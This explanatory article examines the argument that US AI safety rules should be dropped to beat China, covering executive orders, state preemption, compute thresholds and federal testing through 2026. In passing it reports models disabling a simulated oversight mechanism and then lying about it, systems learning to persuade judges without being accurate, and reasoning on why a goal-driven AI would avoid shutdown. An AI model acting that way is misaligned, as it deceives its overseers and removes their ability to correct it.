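# The China-race argument against AI safety rules in the United States

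## The background: rivalry with China, loss of control, and who regulates AI

The China-race argument is the claim that the United States should drop or block a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) because the rule would help China overtake it. President Donald Trump made the argument in the Oval Office on December 11, 2025, while signing an executive order against state AI laws. He told reporters there was "only going to be one winner here", and that it would probably be the United States or China. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, he added that America was "winning by a lot", but that companies could not build in a country where they needed 50 approvals from 50 states. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) quotes him as saying, "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi". But members of Congress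 from both parties, civil liberties groups and consumer groups had pushed for more regulation of AI, according to ClickOrlando (2025), a Florida news site.

Two fears about very capable AI underlie the dispute. One is that China will build it first, and the other is that whoever builds it, American or Chinese, will be unable to control it.

### Losing to China and losing control

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that the US government should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this view doesn't strictly require AGI, only AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, an edge so large that no other state could resist. If AI gives nobody such an edge, losing the race to China is far less frightening.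 They quote a strong statement of the fear from an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

A small lead could grow into a decisive one if AI systems took over AI research, because each generation would help build the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports worries that very advanced AI might cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running an impenetrable missile defence. It also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and that other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. The paper counts war among the dangers of a race, because a state that fears a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis.

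Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines misalignment a little more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions of users or society. It describes two causes of misalignment. First, a developer may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct without becoming more accurate. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin,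 the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A program that cannot find a coin is harmless, but the same kind of fault would be worrying in a system that can make long plans, hide what it is doing and copy itself to other computers. In crude laboratory examples, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not work alone for long enough, or reliably enough, to escape human control in the real world. They also reported that the length of time AI agents can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly. They found too little evidence to tell whether today's faults would grow into loss of control.

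One measure can help against one of these dangers and make the other worse. Suppose a law makes developers test each new model for three months before release. An American company then has three more months in which to find and fix misalignment, and a Chinese competitor without that duty has three months to catch up. Repeal the law and both effects reverse. (Some measures escape the trade-off. Guarding a model against theft keeps it away from China and also keeps copies from running where its developer cannot stop them.)

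Which effect should decide the matter depends on the binding risk, the one that most limits how well things can go. Reducing other risks helps little until that risk falls. As a hypothetical example, suppose a good future requires both that China does not dominate and that people keep control of AI, and that the two are independent. If the chance of avoiding Chinese dominance is 80% and the chance of keeping control is 20%, the chance of a good future is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Loss of control is the binding risk in this example, because removing the Chinese threat entirely would raise the chance of a good future only to 20%.

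Suppose Congress repeals a safety rule, and the repeal raises the chance of avoiding Chinese dominance by ten points, from 80% to 90%, but lowers the chance of keeping control of AI by three points, from 20% to 17%. The chance of a good future, which requires both, falls from 16% to about 15% (0.9 × 0.17). If the chance of keeping control starts at 90% instead, the same repeal raises the chance of a good future from 72% to 78%. Two people who agree on the repeal's effects could therefore disagree about whether to support it because they start from different estimates of the chance of keeping control.

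### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier safety law requires the developers of these models to manage, disclose or report catastrophic risks. Because the most capable models keep changing and companies need to know whether a law applies to them, several laws set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

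That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many. Twenty thousand such chips would need about two months, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at top speed. The threshold therefore exempts universities and nearly all start-ups but covers companies that can pay for very large data centres.

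A threshold based on training computation is attractive because a developer can work out the number before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But computation only roughly tracks ability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including techniques that let a model do more computing while it prepares an answer. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but any count of training operations leaves out the computing that a model does for its answers. Better algorithms also let a newer model match an older one with less training, so a model could fall below the threshold and still have abilities that the legislators meant to cover.

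### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. A president can use one to set up a task force, change what agencies work on, send government lawyers to court, or attach conditions to federal grants where a statute leaves room for them. An order can put duties on private companies only through a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report to the government. The next president can revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025. A statute is harder to make and undo, because it needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to overcome a veto, and it stands until Congress repeals it or a court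 strikes it down.

The December 2025 order could not displace any state law by itself. Only a statute or a regulation authorised by Congress can override state law, and the order is neither, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and relies on Congress to set a national standard.

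### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which puts federal law above state law where the two conflict. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute. For example, Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission override state laws that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services. In conflict preemption, the statute does not mention displacing state law, but a court finds that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The federal government relied on the supremacy of federal law when it sued Texas and Iowa over state immigration laws that conflicted with its own.

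Someone has to raise preemption in court, and companies must obey the state law until a judge rules. Ropes & Gray points out that the conflict theory is difficult to apply to AI because Congress has set up no federal framework for it, so state laws have little to conflict with. Congress had also rejected preemption twice by the end of 2025, which makes it harder to argue that it wanted to keep states from regulating AI.

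If Congress acts, much will depend on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor lets states be stricter, as many are with the minimum wage. A ceiling prevents that, which is why no state may set its own fuel-economy standard for new cars. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set a ceiling on state rules for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by barring "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those areas. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026 Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Even a floor leaves room for dispute over whether a state law that differs from the federal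 one is more protective.

The Constitution limits the states even when Congress has passed no law. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate trade, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or unduly burden trade between states. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down laws in Michigan and New York that favoured local wineries over out-of-state ones in direct sales to customers. But a state law can have large effects elsewhere and still be valid. In 2023 the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although most of the farms are in other states.

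David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, read the clause more broadly. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes his argument that developing a model in one state, training it in another and delivering it over national networks is plainly interstate commerce, and so a matter for the federal government. This is a good reason to think that Congress may regulate AI, but a weaker reason to think that states may not regulate it when Congress hasn't. Goodwin found no sign that the state AI laws in question treat out-of-state companies worse, and California, if anything, is regulating its own companies. Ropes & Gray add that a company could change its AI's output in one state only. That point applies better to rules about a chatbot's answers than to frontier safety laws, because a developer trains a model once for the whole country.

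The states have written most of the AI rules while Congress has held back. Ropes & Gray counts 38 states that adopted AI laws in 2025. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: Biden signs an order with testing and reporting duties for AI developers, in the summary of the law firm Linklaters.
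- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order and, as Axios (2025) reports, makes America's "global AI dominance" official policy.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- January 2026: California's frontier safety law, SB 53, takes effect.
- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
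- June 2, 2026: Trump sets up voluntary early government access to frontier models and, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, disclaims mandatory licensing.
- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law preempts conflicting state AI laws.
- July 23, 2026: Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports the introduction of the FRONTIER Act.
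- December 2026: Congress has still passed no statute preempting state AI laws, and Democrats are due to take over the House in January.

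## The case for fewer rules in order to stay ahead of China

In full, the China-race argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI decides economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States and is trying to overtake it.
3. Safety rules slow American developers appreciably.
4. Those rules do not slow Chinese developers.
5. An American win is better for the world than a Chinese one, for safety as well as for freedom.

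Therefore the United States should remove or block such rules.

The argument depends on the rules slowing American developers but not Chinese ones, since an equal delay would leave the lead unchanged. It also depends on China being close behind. Three months of testing would halve a six-month lead but barely reduce a ten-year one.

A small but lasting slowdown can do more damage than a single delay. Suppose American developers lead China's by six months and both countries otherwise progress at the same speed. A rule that slows American research by 10% would set it back about 1.2 months every year, erasing the lead in five years. This is a reason to object even to rules that seem to slow research only a little.

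Someone could accept all five premises and still want to keep a rule because it prevents more harm than the lost time causes. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University and a critic of the argument, attributes to its defenders the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. Defenders need only the weaker view that the particular rules in dispute add too little safety to justify the delay. But Abiri also points out that the argument assumes the lead will last, a premise missing from the list above. If rivals could erase the lead within months, it would not be worth giving up safety for.

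### What the winner gets, and how close China is

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, stated the first premise when he opened a hearing on May 8, 2025: "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order" (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In an interview later that day, he said the winner would "dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

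Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described a different race at the same hearing. He thought the outcome would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78% of people live outside the United States and China. His example was Huawei, the Chinese company whose subsidised equipment became the backbone of many countries' telephone networks and is now hard to replace. The winner of this race gets customers and influence, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Smith wrote in his testimony that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. A safety rule that made American models more trustworthy might therefore help them spread, even if it delayed them a little.

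Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, shared the Republicans' wish to beat China and said that she was "all for winning". She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI because she thought they would help American companies move faster.

OpenAI (2025) relied heavily on the second premise in its March proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. It described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its main evidence was R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. OpenAI judged R1 to be no better than several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It added that an authoritarian state can quickly gather the data, energy, engineers and money that AI needs.

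Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded calmer at Cruz's hearing two months later. He said American models were the best in the world by "not a huge amount of time", and that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, put the lead at about six months. Trump's remark that America was "winning by a lot" supports the argument less well, since it depends on China being close.

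### Why rules would slow only the American side

Vice President JD Vance's *Remarks* (2025) at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11 rest mainly on the third premise. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said that European privacy law makes small firms choose between endless legal costs and the risk of huge fines, and that some block European users instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

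Cruz cited the 1990s as evidence. Congress deregulated telecommunications and kept the states from taxing the internet, he said, and American technology boomed, while Europe regulated heavily. (He called the 1998 tax ban a ten-year moratorium, but it originally ran for three years and Congress kept renewing it.) By his account, the two economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger.

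This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap regulation caused. Cruz attributed nearly all of it to technology and to shale oil and gas, and the latter has nothing to do with internet law. The European rules he had in mind also differ from a duty to test a frontier model or to report an accident. Still, Cruz applied his argument consistently, objecting even to government "guidance documents" and saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such things.

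The executives objected most strongly to licensing. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before a company could release a model, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed that such requirements would slow innovation. But Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, replied that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval in advance. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, adding that he thought some policy was good but that it could easily go too far. These answers are good evidence of what the companies thought about licensing, but much weaker evidence of what they thought about laws that require a developer to publish a safety plan.

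Another complaint, about a patchwork of state laws, is closer to what states have actually done. Altman found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), its submission for the Action Plan, urged the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models because fragmented rules would slow development. Google also complained that AI policy had long given "disproportionate attention to the risks". OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but many bills never become law, and a count of AI bills of every kind is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. The patchwork problem also comes from having many different rules, so one strict federal law would solve it too.

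In place of state laws, OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to work with a federal office, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute. The office would help develop standards for testing frontier models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, the companies would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The offer would replace a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement, so its value for safety depends on what companies would agree to when the results were inconvenient.

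The companies named other obstacles before safety rules. Google called a shortage of new energy "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. At the hearing, Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness to say in five words what they needed from the government to win. Smith asked for electricians and AI education, and Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, wanted it to be easier to build large things. Altman answered, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy." When OpenAI wrote to the White House again in October 2025, it welcomed the Action Plan's recognition that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. Rules could still have a marginal effect, but its size would have to be measured.

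The fourth premise appears most clearly in OpenAI's March submission, which said that state laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies" (those in the People's Republic of China). This is surely right about enforcement, since a Californian regulator can fine a company in San Francisco but has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its model. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to copyright, arguing that Chinese developers probably have the same data already, whatever American courts decide about training on it. But a full comparison also has to weigh American rules against any that Beijing imposes on Chinese developers.

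For the fifth premise, OpenAI contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. Vance said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and he told other governments that buying subsidised technology from them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". On safety, OpenAI said that DeepSeek's models are more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and that the party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

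If true, these claims are good reasons to prefer that the world use American models. But they concern criminals and governments that misuse AI, and give no reason to think an American company is more likely than a Chinese one to keep control of a very capable system.

### Is loss of control a real danger?

People who make the China-race argument disagree about this, and the argument changes with the answer.

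Many who argue for fewer rules think loss of control is unlikely. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said in September 2026 (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has also dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI is computer code that people build, own and control. He added that it has no drive to survive because it did not evolve as animals did.

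The worry about misalignment doesn't depend on AI having an evolved drive to survive, which it lacks. A system that pursues almost any goal over a long period has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In laboratory tests, models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism without needing a survival instinct.

Vance took a milder position. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". Still, for anyone who puts the chance of losing control of AI near zero, a small drawback is enough reason to reject a rule meant to prevent it.

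Others want a lead over China because they take the danger of AI seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He expected AI to surpass people in most respects within a few years and thought controlling it would be an unsolved and dangerous problem. He argued that a neck-and-neck race would be the worst setting for this work, because neither side would dare to stop. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to slow down at the critical moment and make the technology safe.

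Suppose American developers find that a new system is deceiving its testers and that the fault will take six months to fix. If they are a year ahead of China, they can fix it and still finish first, but if they are only two months ahead, they have to choose between using a system they don't trust and letting China go first, perhaps with a system that has the same fault. A safety rule passed today may make that choice more likely, because it uses up some of the lead on models that can't yet escape anyone's control.

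Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to answer than Andreessen's. Critics can't rebut it merely by showing that AI is dangerous, since Aschenbrenner agrees. New evidence of misalignment weakens the claim that AI is harmless, but it strengthens the case for a lead over China by making time to work on the problem more valuable.

The weak point is the step from wanting a lead to opposing safety rules. A lead improves safety only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work, and an American company's nearest competitor is often another American company. Even with a year's lead over China, OpenAI would still be competing with Google. Espionage could also erase the lead, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted far tighter security at the companies. He expected the US government to eventually take charge of the most advanced work, so he was hardly arguing that companies should be left alone. A law that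 made developers stop when a model failed certain tests would be one way to make sure they use the lead for safety. Anyone who uses the argument against such a law has to explain why developers would stop without it.

### Who has changed position

Altman has changed his position more than once. In May 2023 he urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told Cruz that requiring approval in advance would be disastrous, and told Schatz that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

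On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Garekar reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

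These executives now think the danger is more urgent, and they are more willing to look for a way to slow down without losing the race. This doesn't mean they now support state safety laws. Amodei asked for common standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. A slowdown that included China would not hand it the lead, so a person could support one and still believe that a rule binding only Americans would help China.

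Trump, Huang and David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the call. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said. Sacks told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down by themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei had already said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Sacks's advice is also at odds with the China-race argument, because a company that followed it would accept a handicap its rivals don't share. Under that argument, the United States must never accept such a handicap.

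### The objection that companies profit from the argument

Abiri thinks the argument survives because it is useful to powerful people. He says technology companies would rather be free than accountable, and politicians like a simple story. OpenAI's submission gives this suspicion some support, because the company used the rivalry with China to ask for two quite different favours, relief from copyright rules and relief from state AI bills. Meyer (2025) describes both in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. After the hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman in writing whether the United States should treat intellectual property more as China does. Altman replied that existing American law, which allows some "fair use" of copyrighted work, had served the country well.

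But a company's interest in a conclusion doesn't make the argument for it false. If California can enforce its laws against OpenAI but not DeepSeek, that remains true even if OpenAI benefits from saying so. And some of the argument's supporters don't sell AI. The think tank R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the Paris speech as a rejection of European-style regulation.

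The other side can make the same charge. Vance told the Paris summit that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he sought rules to protect established companies from newer ones. Trump drew the opposite inference from the same event, that Amodei was asking for rules that would ruin him. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the whole thing was a hoax.

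A company's stake in the outcome matters when other people have to take its word. A developer knows how many weeks its staff spend complying with a law, but outsiders can't easily check, so companies' claims about the third premise deserve some skepticism until somebody measures how much time compliance takes. The second premise is easier to check, because anyone can give American and Chinese models the same tasks and compare the results.

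## The repeal of federal AI oversight in 2025 and its partial return in 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the main federal rules for frontier AI developers came from President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. The order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Most of these were tasks for the government itself, and only a few led to duties for companies.

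### What Biden's order required of developers

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports, under the Defense Production Act, from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The term covered general-purpose models good enough at dangerous tasks to pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, even if they had safeguards. The order gave three examples: a model that helps non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a model that finds and exploits software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and a model that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is how a misaligned system might escape its developer.

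Until the Commerce Department came up with something better, the duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Their developers had to report on:

- **Training:** what they were doing or planning, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need to copy the model), and how the company guarded them.
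- **Safety tests:** the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the last report had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at top speed could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the government would have known where anyone could train a frontier model quickly.

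The order did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model, so Altman's later complaint that approval in advance would be "disastrous" doesn't apply to it. A company that already tested its models had the results on file, and writing them up should have taken little time compared with months of training. A critic could reasonably worry more that secret plans would leak, or that reporting would later grow into licensing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

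Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Washington could have used these reports to identify Chinese developers who rented American chips.

### The repeal of January 2025

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 orders and memoranda to be revoked, including others on climate, immigration and the Covid-19 pandemic. In the opening paragraph, Trump complained of diversity programmes, open borders and overregulation, but he gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and OpenAI soon cited the model as proof of a narrowing lead. R1 can't have prompted the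 repeal, because Trump had promised it during the campaign.

Trump made the competitive argument three days later, in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and described some existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), said that Biden's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". It also credited the second order with revoking Biden's order, which Trump had already done on January 20. Neither document includes an estimate of how much the reports had slowed anyone.

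Neither document names China, which makes them weaker evidence that the China-race argument drove the repeal. "Dominance" over all countries includes dominance over China, and within weeks Vance and OpenAI were naming China as the rival. But Trump had already decided on repeal by then. The China-race argument probably did more to justify the repeal afterwards, and to keep the duties from coming back, than to cause it.

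The revocation removed the legal basis for the compulsory reports and cancelled the instruction to write the rule on foreign training runs. Cancelling that instruction is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead of China. Biden's order had also amended an older declaration of a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and Trump informed Congress that the emergency remained in effect. The Defense Production Act is a statute, so a later president could use it to demand reports again. Agencies' existing work under Biden's order did not lapse automatically. The January 23 order required officials to review all of it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

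That order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, but it imposed no new duties on developers to replace the old ones.

### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The most important survivor of the repeal was the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that Biden's Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute had no power to demand anything, but OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. Because these agreements were voluntary, they did not depend on Biden's order.

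Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and to focus on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

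The change was smaller than the new name suggests, since the body kept testing models for dangerous abilities. However, a focus on demonstrable risks is poorly suited to misalignment. Testers can show that a model gives useful advice on a weapon, but it is much harder to show that a model would deceive its developers once it was more capable. By the time somebody can demonstrate such deception outside a laboratory, it may be too late to do much about it.

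*Winning the Race*, the Action Plan published in July 2025, presented AI as a race that was "America's to win" and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American technology.

Yet America's AI Action Plan kept a good deal of safety research. It recommended a government programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on control, the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if its aims are bad. The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to rely on in defence. It also recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that it examine Chinese models.

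Interpretability and control research directly addresses the risk of losing control of AI, arguably more than Biden's reports did. The plan shows that an administration committed to winning the race could still see a use for this research, because an army can't use a system it doesn't trust. But the plan placed no obligations on companies, not even to tell CAISI if they discovered that a model was deceiving testers.

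### Mythos and the order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the model as "very powerful", and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about it, as Binkley and O'Brien report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

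The banks faced a much more concrete problem than loss of control. Mythos could find flaws in software they were already running, and hackers might soon have a similar model. Some of Trump's allies therefore wanted a better way to get such models to trusted security experts first.

The White House drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily show their models to the government before release. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare.

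Trump gave the China-race argument as his reason for postponing the signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he wanted to avoid "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his view that the order "could have been a blocker".

Others gave different reasons for dropping the signing. Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives couldn't attend. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump in the hours before. Semafor reports that they persuaded the White House to drop the signing, with help from officials on the National Economic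 Council and in Vance's office who favoured faster AI development. But the industry was divided, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump's words are good evidence that the China-race argument appealed to him, or at least that he expected it to appeal to others, but they don't show that it decided the matter.

The argument deserves some weight. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, half of the six-month lead that Senator Lummis had described a year earlier. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing before release was a "reasonable idea", but she also thought it could slow development a great deal if it took too long. But a developer can keep using its new model and training the next one while officials run their tests, so a wait before release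 mainly delays customers. The delay would matter most in the race that Brad Smith described, for users in other countries, because a Chinese company could sign them up in the meantime.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on June 2, 12 days after postponing it. Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the signed text was almost the same as a leaked draft from May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to consult. The objections raised in May therefore shortened government access by up to 60 days per model, under a scheme that was voluntary for companies.

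The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

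The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that this part does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Cameron, in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), describes the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Trump did accept that the government should examine frontier models before release, which he had balked at two weeks earlier. But Cameron wrongly describes Biden's approach as also voluntary, when the reports under Biden's order were compulsory.

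| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Designated by the NSA's director for their cyber abilities |
| What the government receives | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Risks considered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control and others | Cyberattacks |
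| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The later order goes further in one respect, because an agency with access to a model can test it instead of relying on the company's own account. In most other respects, the government regained less oversight than it had given up. A developer can decline to take part, perhaps when its results are worst, and the scheme doesn't cover a deceptive model that is mediocre at hacking. Hacking skill would help a misaligned system escape, so the NSA's tests may help show how dangerous such a system would be, but they provide little evidence of whether a model is misaligned.

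The competitive language hardly changed. Trump wrote in the order that America led the world partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" as one aim. The same goal had been a reason for ending federal reporting in January 2025 and now accompanied federal testing, so a commitment to American leadership evidently doesn't determine how much oversight there should be.

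### How export controls halted two Anthropic models

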